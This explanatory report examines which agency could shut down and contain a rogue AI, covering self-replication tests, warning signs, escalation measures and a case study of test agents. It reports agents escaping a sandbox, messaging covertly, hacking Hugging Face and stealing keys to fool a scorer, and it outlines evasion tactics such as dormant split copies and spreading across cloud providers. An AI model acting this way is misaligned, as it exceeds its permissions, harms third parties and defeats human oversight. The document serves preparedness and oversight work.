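# Which government agency should shut down and contain a rogue AI?

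## What is a rogue AI, and why does it matter who would stop it?

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developer and operator did not intend, and that they cannot readily stop. A chatbot that insults a customer does something nobody intended, but its operator can switch it off within minutes, so no government needs a plan for that. If a system keeps running after the people responsible for it want it stopped, perhaps because copies of it run on machines they do not control, someone else has to act, and it is not obvious who.

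An AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. These numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a file. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of research, puts the cost of making a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file costs very little by comparison, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A rogue AI may therefore be running in several places at once, and stopping one copy would leave the others running.

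The computing power is harder to get than the file. The most capable models need specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres, and many users rent them instead of buying. In cloud computing, a provider rents out its servers over the internet on demand. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight, could in principle rent a server as a person does if it had an account and a means of payment.

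A rogue AI need not be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary, and Bengio and colleagues set the bar higher, at "all or almost all cognitive tasks". A system well short of either standard could still be very hard to stop if it were good at breaking into computers.

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Definitions of this term vary too. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which draws 12 scenarios from a review of 130 works, uses it for outcomes of widely varying severity. The mildest, "deviation", causes some harm but too little to count as a national-level event in US risk assessments.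 "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. The bounded kind is the relevant one for choosing an agency, because a company can usually clean up a deviation by itself and nobody would survive to respond to strict loss of control.

Shutdown means stopping a system from running, and either its operator or whoever controls the computers can do it. Containment means keeping the system from reaching other computers, money or people, and keeping anyone from starting it again. One can happen without the other. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that a contained system may still exist, for instance as dormant copies on scattered devices. If the authorities lift the containment before removing those copies, they again face an uncontained system.

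### Where the system runs

If a rogue AI is running on its developer's own machines, the developer's staff can stop it by ending the process, cancelling its passwords and access keys or, as a last resort, cutting the power. They also know the model better than any outsider does. But they might fail to notice the problem, or hesitate to act. An agent inside an AI company might start copies of itself on the company's computers without permission, which researchers call a rogue deployment. *Landmark new METR report*, 80,000 Hours' account of a study by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, traces the motive to training that rewards agents for appearing to solve a problem by whatever means they find. A company would also be reluctant to switch off its most valuable product on an outsider's warning. An agency handling a rogue AI on a developer's own machines needs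 the legal power to order a shutdown and enough technical knowledge to check that the company has carried it out, but it does not need military force.

If a rogue AI is running on rented servers, its developer may be able to do little except ask the cloud provider to stop it. The provider controls the machines and can quickly suspend an account and stop its servers, but identifying the right account is hard. The customer on record might be a shell company or a stolen identity, and a server running a rogue AI may look much like any other customer's. The AI might also spread its copies over several providers and pay each in a different way, so that when one provider stops a copy, the remaining copies start a replacement. The largest models may be somewhat easier to find, because their weights may not fit in the memory of a single standard server and each copy would then need a group of machines.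 But many legitimate customers rent the same hardware, so it is unclear how far this would narrow the search. The agency needs a quick legal way to reach several companies at once, and it has to follow accounts and payments from one to the next, which is closer to the ordinary work of cybercrime police than to that of an AI research institute.

A rogue AI is harder to stop when it runs on machines that neither its developer nor a cooperative provider controls. If it has broken into other people's computers, each owner could shut down their own machine, but the owners do not know the AI is there. If the machines are in another country, their owner or that country's government can stop them. A foreign agency has to ask for help or break in itself, which may violate the other country's sovereignty. Intelligence services and armed forces have means of breaking in that a regulator lacks, but diplomats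 may matter more than either.

A rogue AI is harder to contain if its weights have been openly published. Many developers let anyone download their models' weights, and Bengio and colleagues describe such a release as irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but everyone who has already downloaded it still has it. Stolen weights would pose much the same problem, although no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. An agency could still shut down any copy it found, but it could not guarantee full containment, because someone could always start another copy.

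These situations can follow one another in a single incident. A system might start on its developer's machines, rent servers with stolen money, and then move to hacked computers abroad. The agency best placed to act at the start may have no authority two days later.

### A first guess at the agency

People who follow AI safety have discussed online who is responsible for shutting down a rogue AI, and their first guess was a cybercrime unit somewhere within the US Department of Defense. They argued that the agency should ideally be international, because a rogue AGI could easily cross borders and might even bargain with, bribe or blackmail governments. Otherwise, it should at least be able to act quickly in other countries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation founded in 2023, seemed to them the most alert to the problem. But they doubted whether it could pursue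 a system aggressively across borders, where a response might have to escalate quickly from cyber-defence to conventional strikes on data centres.

This is only a guess, based entirely on reach and speed. Such a unit may lack the legal authority to act, and its staff may know nothing about AI models. The same discussion produced a more useful standard, that a serious candidate should at least hold drills. It could rehearse a shutdown against a simulated rogue AI, with human specialists helping to play the AI's part where present systems are too weak to do so convincingly. A drill would be better evidence of an agency's fitness than its reputation, because officials would have to find out whom they would call and what they may lawfully order.

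Others in the discussion thought that cybercrime units had to be part of any answer, because their investigators are used to constant change and the internet is where an AI system would most naturally do harm. They also thought the trouble was more likely to start with an AI agent committing crimes from its original machine than with one copying itself elsewhere.

However, a rogue AI might not commit any crimes. It could pay for its servers by doing freelance work or selling software subscriptions. Police investigations usually begin with a victim or a complaint, and here there would be neither. If early rogue systems support themselves this way, cloud providers, payment companies and the original developer would be the first able to notice, and a police-led agency would depend on them to report what they saw.

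### Would any agency get the chance to act?

All of this assumes there would be time to respond. On one view, there would be none if AI systems improved very fast after reaching roughly human ability, for instance by redesigning themselves. The first rogue AGI to seriously threaten humanity would then very likely be the last, because it would outplan its opponents from the start and even a well-drilled agency would have no serious chance to oppose it.

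The opposing view is based on existing AI systems, which have achieved impressive results in mathematics and coding but are weak at long-term planning. They also need enormous amounts of computing power and data, which may make it hard for them to improve themselves quickly. An early rogue system of this type could be dangerous but still have weaknesses that a prepared opponent could exploit. Its power might also grow slowly enough for somebody to intervene.

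The evidence that AI agents plan poorly is quickly going out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents still consistently failed on longer tasks and lost track of their own progress, but that the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's 2026 estimate is closer to four months. The need for computing power seems a more lasting weakness, because chips can be traced through their owners, electricity bills and locations. But a strongly superhuman system might invent a way to run on far less computing power, and the first rogue AGI might come from a different approach to AI altogether.

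Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider catastrophic loss of control implausible, either because they think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour first. If these experts are right, the agency would have little to do.

Gruetzemacher proposes a planning scheme that accounts for the disagreement about speed. Where regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need plans for containing the system, removing it and recovering afterwards. Where it would be impossible, a response plan is useless by definition, so governments have to build resilience beforehand, for example by fitting energy infrastructure with physical off-switches that only humans can operate. The hope is that such measures would turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones. Even someone who expects very fast progress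 therefore has a reason to want preparation, but it has to come earlier and rely less on emergency powers. Gruetzemacher also suggests that credible containment measures might deter an AI system that was considering a bid for control. This claim is much more speculative, since it assumes that the system would weigh its chances of success.

An emergency agency is therefore useful when an AI system is strong enough to escape its developer but weak enough for people to catch. Nobody knows how wide that range of ability is or how long it will last. But planning and drills cost little compared with the damage from a single limited loss of control, which seems enough to justify the agency without settling the argument about speed.

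### Can AI systems copy themselves yet?

Where the band begins depends a good deal on whether an AI can get onto new machines and stay there. In November 2024, METR published a threat model for this called rogue replication, in which AI systems spread copies of themselves across the internet beyond human control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives its own definition, in which an agent or a small group of agents gains the ability to copy itself, secure computing power and evade shutdown, producing a population that outlives its original task. The organisation that first deployed the agents may believe it has retired them, even though their actions still trace back to it. Once the copies have spread, no party can enforce a shutdown, because no authority covers all the systems they run on.

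People who take this threat seriously compare it with hacker networks and insurgent groups. If the copies worked in dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, the police might shut down many without finding them all. Operating this way would take considerable skill in cybersecurity and concealment, though not superhuman ability. Tests of those skills are therefore informative, because a system that clearly lacks them is unlikely to survive long as an independent agent, whatever its aims.

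The UK AI Security Institute has run tests of this sort using RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations it built. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20, covering four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

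The rise is steep, but the AI Security Institute tested simplified versions of the real tasks in controlled environments, so a model would not necessarily replicate in the real world 60 per cent of the time. The leading models did best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep control of them. A real attempt would also have to get through the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. For example, a system that managed each of four independent stages 60 per cent of the time would complete all four in about 13 per cent of attempts. But a system that can easily try again needs only one success, so much depends on whether somebody detects the failed attempts. The institute judged the models of 2025 unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

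Being able to self-replicate is also different from being inclined to. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server when the researchers gave it the opportunity. By the end of 2025, the institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Both findings predate the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted against real systems without authorisation in three incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places these incidents at Level 2 of its loss-of-control scale. Later testing by other groups is consistent with the institute's replication results. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that containment will become much harder once models with this ability run on cheap,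 widely available hardware.

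## What would the responsible agency have to be able to do?

A response to a rogue AI has about eight steps. Responders have to notice that something is wrong, confirm that an AI system is out of control and not following a criminal's instructions, decide how far to go, order a shutdown and carry it out. They then have to find and remove any copies, preserve the evidence and restore the services they interrupted. Most of this comes from ordinary computer security. Gruetzemacher's version closely follows the incident-response cycle of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which organisations use when somebody breaks into their computers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) describes similar Chinese guidelines for emergencies at generative AI services, with four phases from prevention to reconstruction. The steps are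 harder with a rogue AI because it may adapt to what the responders do, and because the agency in charge will probably own none of the machines involved.

The main published proposals each cover part of the sequence. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, concentrates on detection, when to raise the alarm and what developers should prepare. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, deals with warning signs. Gruetzemacher's proposal leaves out detection and confirmation and starts when officials already know what they face. The three fit together fairly well, but none settles which warning signs should trigger which measures.

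### Noticing a rogue AI

A government depends on companies to tell it about a rogue AI, because they hold most of the information that would reveal one. Somani and colleagues found that detection currently relies on tests before a model's release and on the developer's own monitoring, with little checking by independent evaluators. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, and if its weights are public, there may be nobody monitoring it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which governments had to rely on whatever the developer chose to share.

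The agency needs a law that makes companies report incidents, and staff on call who can tell whether a report is serious. Some jurisdictions already set reporting deadlines, which are 24 hours in the most urgent cases. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. But the 24 hours start only when the developer notices the incident, and The Future Society (2026) lists late detection among the main points from a roundtable on AI incidents. Somani and colleagues also want governments to track computing power and to protect employees who report problems. Either measure would give the agency a source of information that does not depend on the developer's management.

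It also has to know what to look for. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method from intelligence services, which draw up a list of things an adversary would probably do before an attack and then watch for them. Their list for AI has seven entries:

- scheming, in which a system pursues its own goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation of vulnerable users or human operators, a heading that also covers coordination with other AI systems to get around human control
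- deception, by false statements or by leaving out something important
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or replacement
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as data, access rights or human help
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a wrong goal that happened to give good results in training
- drift, in which a system's good behaviour wears away over repeated use.

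Unauthorised acquisition of resources is probably the most useful of these to a government, because it can leave traces outside the developer's company, such as a payment or a new account. Scheming is visible mainly to people who can read the system's logs or its reasoning. None of the seven is enough by itself to justify declaring an emergency. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven have already appeared across experiments, academic research and real use, so an agency that mobilised every time an AI system deceived somebody would be responding constantly.

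One proposed scale has warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the behaviour appears only in research, and at Level 2 there are isolated incidents in real use. Level 3 means a consistent pattern across several incidents. Level 4 means widespread incidents with concealment and measurable harm, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work. The scale mostly measures how common the problem has become, which could help a government decide when to hire staff and run drills. It is less helpful during an actual emergency, because one system could escape while the overall level was still 2, and Level 5 would mean that the response had already failed.

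The sources also differ on how much warning to expect. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, which would give the levels time to rise. Gruetzemacher includes slow cases but also plans for a highly capable system that escapes suddenly and has to be caught before it establishes itself.

### Confirming that nobody is behind it

Suppose several cloud companies report that an AI agent is renting their servers with stolen cards and using them to break into banks. If a criminal told it to do this, the police can arrest the criminal, and the agent may stop once the criminal is no longer running it. If a foreign government is behind the attack, the response will involve diplomats and perhaps the military. If nobody is behind it, there is nobody to arrest or threaten, and officials have to shut down the machines the agent runs on.

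Misidentifying who or what caused an incident could be dangerous, particularly if one country blames another for something an AI did on its own. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a robot insurgency, players took the roles of senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response. A criminal might also launch an agent and then lose control of it, in which case both the police and the people hunting for copies of the agent would be needed.

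Investigators would look for instructions someone gave the agent, check whether its operator could still stop it, and trace the money to see whether it ended up with a person. They could also give the developer's own copy of the model the same task to see whether it behaved the same way. This takes cybercrime investigators and people who understand AI models, working from the same evidence. They need logs and customer records within hours, and a legal way to get them that fast. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes letting an agency query the model extensively, examine some of its internal workings and read its technical documents. These powers are meant for finding the cause afterwards, but they would be just as useful at this stage.

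An AI that causes an incident without human direction may not be resisting control. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial loss of control, where a system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, where, for example, many AI agents react to one another too quickly for people to intervene. Circuit-breakers suit the accidental kind. These automatic cut-offs, like those that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast, interrupt the interaction so that people can check the systems before restarting them. If the system is adversarial, the measures have to stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher concedes that responders need to recognise the difference early and that the framework does not explain how.

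### Deciding how far to go

To decide whether to shut down a rogue AI, the agency would have to estimate what the AI can do, know roughly where it is running, and know something about what else a shutdown would stop. A data centre that hosts a rogue AI may also host a hospital's records. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and AI companies' safety frameworks also differ in their approach.

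Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb is that officials should take a measure once the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the measure would do. The measures fall into three classes. Class 0 includes anything up to disrupting a single data centre. Class 1 restricts infrastructure more widely, for instance by shutting down a cloud provider's operations in a whole region or cutting parts of a network. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as the power supply. Doing so would probably affect billions of people by interrupting medicine, food and water, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for an imminent loss of human power over the future and requires very strong evidence and the highest political authority.

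If officials applied the rule only to damage they could already see, they would wait too long, because an AI that is quietly copying itself may have done almost no harm yet. They would have to compare the harm the measure would cause with the damage they expect from the AI, and they can only guess at that damage. The harm from shutting down a cloud region is much easier to see, and the people affected will complain, which probably biases officials towards waiting.

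An agency could reduce the problem by deciding in advance who can approve which measures. A duty officer might be allowed to stop machines in one data centre, while only the head of government could approve a national measure. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers also write down their escalation procedures and practise them regularly. This matters because developers will usually make the first decisions.

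### Giving the order and carrying it out

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, the agency coordinates emergency containment. Coordination may be enough if the company is willing to act. But a company that disputes the evidence, or expects customers to sue when their services go down, may refuse to act without an order. The agency then needs the power to issue a binding one, ideally with legal protection for companies that obey. The order has to identify the right accounts, machines or model versions, so someone with technical knowledge has to help draft it.

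The company's engineers will carry out most shutdowns, since they know the machines. The agency's job is to check that they have succeeded. A rogue AI with access to the company's control systems might falsify the logs, so inspectors would want evidence that is harder to fake, such as a physical measurement of the building's electricity use. Inspectors need the right to enter the building and must know what to measure. For automatic cut-offs, Gruetzemacher recommends a fail-safe design, in which interfering with the cut-off disconnects the AI system.

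The agency would have to be able to preserve evidence while shutting down the AI. A computer loses the contents of its working memory when the power goes, and that memory may show what the AI was doing and where it sent its copies. Responders would ideally disconnect the machine from the network and record its memory before turning it off, but they may have to skip this if people are in immediate danger. The agency would need forensic specialists and the authority to stop companies from deleting their logs. It would probably also want to keep a copy of the model to find out how it escaped. That copy would be dangerous, so it would have to stay offline, with very few people able to reach it.

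### Removing the copies and restoring services

The agency would have to remove whatever remains of the AI, which Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation. Dormant copies make this particularly difficult. In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, an AI splits its weights across many people's phones and computers and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds signs that the authorities are relaxing containment, it reassembles the AI and restarts it. Gruetzemacher admits that such a system might need too much computation and run very slowly. The AI would also need access to many devices in advance, so only one with strong hacking or persuasion skills could attempt this.

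To find copies of the AI, the agency would need network records that show where the weights might have gone, and people who can recognise a model after somebody, or the AI itself, has altered the file. Cloud providers can search their own machines. Private computers are harder to search, because the agency needs a legal basis for accessing them when their owners have done nothing wrong. US courts have already allowed similar access to deal with botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

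Nobody can prove that no copy of the AI remains, so an official eventually has to accept some risk and let services return. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode" with limited functions while specialists check them. Replacing all the affected hardware would give almost complete confidence, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would pay for it unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival. After a Class 1 or Class 2 measure, the outage may itself be a disaster, since losing digital services for days could badly disrupt supply chains. The agency needs to know which services people depend on most and have working relationships with the companies and emergency services that restore them.

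This is also why Gruetzemacher puts so much emphasis on building resilience before an incident. Backup power and stockpiles of food and medicine would make containment less harmful, so leaders would be more willing to order it. The agencies that prepare a country for floods and blackouts would do most of this work, and few of them employ AI specialists.

### What a delay costs

As an illustration, assume that the number of copies of a rogue AI doubles once a day, which is an invented rate. An agency that responded after 2 days would face 4 times as many copies as at the start, while one that responded after 15 days would face 32,768 times as many.

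By the same arithmetic, a partial clean-up may not be enough. If responders removed 99 per cent of the copies at once and the rest kept doubling daily, there would be as many as before in less than a week. Removing half of them every day would only hold the number steady.

Real growth would slow down, mainly because copies need computing power. If each copy of a large model needed a server with eight AI chips, the copies of a single original would fill about 262,000 chips after 15 days, and renting that many unnoticed would be very hard. The copies would also need money, providers would close accounts with bad payments, and some attempts at copying would fail. An AI trying to stay hidden might deliberately spread slowly. A smaller model that ran on ordinary computers could use far more machines and keep growing for longer.

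The available computing power limits the number of running copies, however fast they double. If they doubled every hour, there would be about 281 trillion times as many after two days, far more than all the computers in the world could run, so growth would have to flatten well before then. After that, further delay would add few copies, but it would give the AI time to spread to more countries, hide backups and prepare for a response.

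Gruetzemacher uses the term "self-exfiltration window" for the short period after a highly capable system has escaped but before it has backups in several places. During that window, the system still depends on identifiable computers and network connections, so an agency that acts in time may need only a few phone calls to the right companies. Nobody knows how long the window would last, and much of it may pass while the developer is monitoring the system, before the government hears anything.

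### When the copies are out of the developer's reach

Once copies of the AI are running on other people's machines, the developer can help mainly by describing what to look for. The agency has to get cloud providers to close the AI's accounts and refuse new rentals to customers whose identity they cannot confirm. It also has to get payment companies to freeze the AI's money. Ideally, all these companies would act at the same moment, before the remaining copies could start replacements. To coordinate this, the agency needs a list of contacts who answer at any hour, a secure way to share the AI's accounts and addresses, and legal authority over every company on the list.

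If the agency cannot identify the accounts, it might have to stop a large group of machines, including many that belong to ordinary customers. Gruetzemacher expects the shutdown needed to become much larger once an AI has spread beyond one data centre, because it will probably be in many places and shutting down two or three data centres is unlikely to be enough.

All of this assumes the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated system, or a large population of fairly simple agents, may have spread to consumer devices instead. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

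### The extreme options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened the survival of the US government or of humanity. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, chose three options that the country could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect. The analysis is preliminary and includes no experiments.

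The most targeted option is to use another AI against the rogue one. A "hunter/killer AI" would spread across computers, find the rogue system and delete it. A cruder version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto machines and use up their computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Both would need advanced hacking abilities, which Vermeer assumes would be available because the rogue AI would presumably have them too.

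The hunter AI would be difficult to control. Heavy restrictions may cause it to lose to an opponent that has none, but without them its makers may end up with a second rogue AI. The hunter might have an important advantage in computing power, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to rely on hacked devices. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them later, to remove a rogue AI that other measures had already contained, because they do not immediately cut off the computers and power it needs.

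A global internet shutdown would try to stop the copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considered three ways of doing it:

- **Routing.** Networks tell one another which paths lead to which addresses. If nearly all the largest backbone operators withdrew their paths at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these operators are probably outside the United States, which would have to gain control of them all at the same time.
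- **The domain name system.** This system translates website names into numerical addresses, and 12 organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this option more practical. Local copies of the records would keep many names working for about a day, though, and an AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
- **Physical disconnection.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would still carry some of it.

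Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and delete its copies without using the internet, and an AI built to hunt the copies would also struggle to reach them. Meanwhile, the shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and industrial systems. A capable AI might cope with the disruption better than the people trying to stop it, because much of what the shutdown removes is there for human convenience.

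The last option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead detonated in space produces a burst of energy that can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. At its peak the field could reach 50,000 volts per metre, which would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field to a tenth, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Vermeer concludes that nobody could know the real effect without setting off such a pulse.

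An electromagnetic pulse attack would also take many warheads, because each detonation would produce a field above 75 per cent of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would need time to recover between detonations. Other nuclear powers might mistake the operation for a first strike and retaliate. The pulse could also cripple the electricity grid but leave an AI with shielded machines or good backups able to continue. Vermeer thinks the attack may not be a viable option, and that officials who know the targets would do better to cut the power to a data centre or a region.

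Gruetzemacher largely accepts this analysis, but was a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. The analysis does at least suggest that having extreme weapons is a poor reason to choose an agency. The head of government would have to authorise their use whoever led the response. Vermeer puts more hope in prevention and in coordination that partners arrange before a crisis, which would allow quick local and national action.

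### Five tests for an agency

The agency should have the legal power to demand information, order a shutdown and authorise a search for copies of the AI. If it could only advise, it would depend on every company agreeing with it. These powers have to cover cloud providers as well as AI developers, and apply even when there is no human suspect.

The agency should have enough technical skill to tell a rogue AI from one a criminal is using, and to verify a shutdown without relying on the developer's word. This requires knowledge of AI models, digital forensics and cloud computing. The agency could borrow some of the experts from elsewhere, provided they already know their roles.

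The agency would need a legal right to see developers' and cloud providers' logs, but that right is of little use unless its staff know whom to call and how to read the logs. A good test is whether, before an emergency, they have secure contacts at the main companies and have looked at those companies' systems.

The agency would have to act quickly, counting from the first warning until the machines stop and including any wait for a court or a minister. Stopping them within hours would be a reasonable aim for a single provider. A slower agency might still investigate or restore services well, but it should not be responsible for giving the first order.

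The agency also needs to be able to act across borders, through its own powers or through partners who will act when it asks. For example, it should be able to get a server in another country switched off the same night, and know whom to ask. Shamir and colleagues found that international negotiations were too slow during their simulated crises. Chatham House recommends that governments draft commitments in advance so they can adopt them quickly. It also recommends direct channels between technical experts, which proved useful during the WannaCry ransomware attack.

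## How have governments done so far, in real incidents and in exercises?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to do so. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed the agents from its systems, and about a week later the two companies worked out whose agents they were. The FBI heard about the attack before OpenAI noticed it, but neither company's account of the response mentions a government agency acting to stop the agents.

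### What the agents did at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the public internet on 8 July and began looking for material to help with their tasks. They broke into the systems behind Hugging Face's live service on 11 July and were active there until 13 July.

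Within 13 hours of first running commands there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They copied passwords and access keys, and downloaded four private collections of the company's source code. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions they took between 9 and 13 July, including 7,677 on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

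The agents did less damage than this access would have allowed. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem to be connected with the tests. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. A fault in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face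 mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

These agents were not quite a rogue AI, because they were test runs that OpenAI had started and could stop once it knew what they were doing. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how anyone would shut down a system that had escaped its developer, though it is better evidence about how long people take to notice a problem and whom they tell.

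### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In May, agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared storage system that was supposed to hold only software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

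The agents' activity overloaded the storage system, which failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline and cancelled the agents' access. OpenAI rebuilt the system, resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and had agents on the internet again within a day. The leaders responsible for incidents had not understood how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them.

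This is a problem for proposals that rely on companies to report incidents. The staff who saw the June alert did not think it serious enough to stop a test, so they probably would not have reported it to a government. A reporting law might have worked better on 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security incident, six days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the law would have had to cover incidents that were still entirely inside the company, and the official who received the report would have had to see why it mattered, which OpenAI's leaders had not done.

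OpenAI has since changed its rules. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring of the models' reasoning finds something worrying. For the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it made that estimate knowing what the agents had done. The pause rule seems sensible because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

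### Who stopped the agents

Hugging Face detected the attack with software that uses language models to separate real threats from routine security alerts. Its staff fixed the flaws the agents had used, removed the agents from the affected servers, rebuilt those servers and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company described the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model the agents used.

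The attack may also have been ending on its own. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and they do not know why. OpenAI was not trying to stop the attack then because it did not know about it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So it is hard to say how much longer the agents would have continued if Hugging Face had responded more slowly.

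On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found its own agents on 19 July because they had started attacking OpenAI too. A security alert came at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords after the attack, and both companies had come across the same outside account, which showed that they had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

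The rest of the shutdown took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the family of research models mainly responsible, and it locked away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the specific model involved and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which was still handling a small amount of traffic. These later steps were less urgent because on the first day OpenAI had stopped the test that caused the trouble. Still, it needed ten days to find every version, even though it was searching its own computers with full access and has described no opposition during this stage. An agency searching other people's computers should expect to take longer.

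The clean-up had also missed keys and code that the first agents had left in storage. Earlier, on 19 July, agents using a different internal model found them and used them to regain administrator access. What an AI leaves behind can therefore be dangerous even if no copy of the AI survives, because another system may find and use it. Whoever checks a shutdown would have to look for stolen keys and abandoned tools as well as model weights.

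### What the US government did

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, at most five days after it began. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the intrusion only after the FBI had been alerted and the threat contained, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The US government therefore first heard about the attack from Hugging Face, the victim, rather than OpenAI, the developer.

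It is unclear what the investigators did with the report. On 16 July they knew that an AI system had carried out an attack, but not which system it was or who owned it. Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified the system. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* raised the question of whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, since its chief executive strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. Schneier, a security writer, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. That law mainly targets people who break into computers on purpose, which OpenAI's staff apparently did not do. A prosecution might make companies more careful, but it would come too late to stop an agent.

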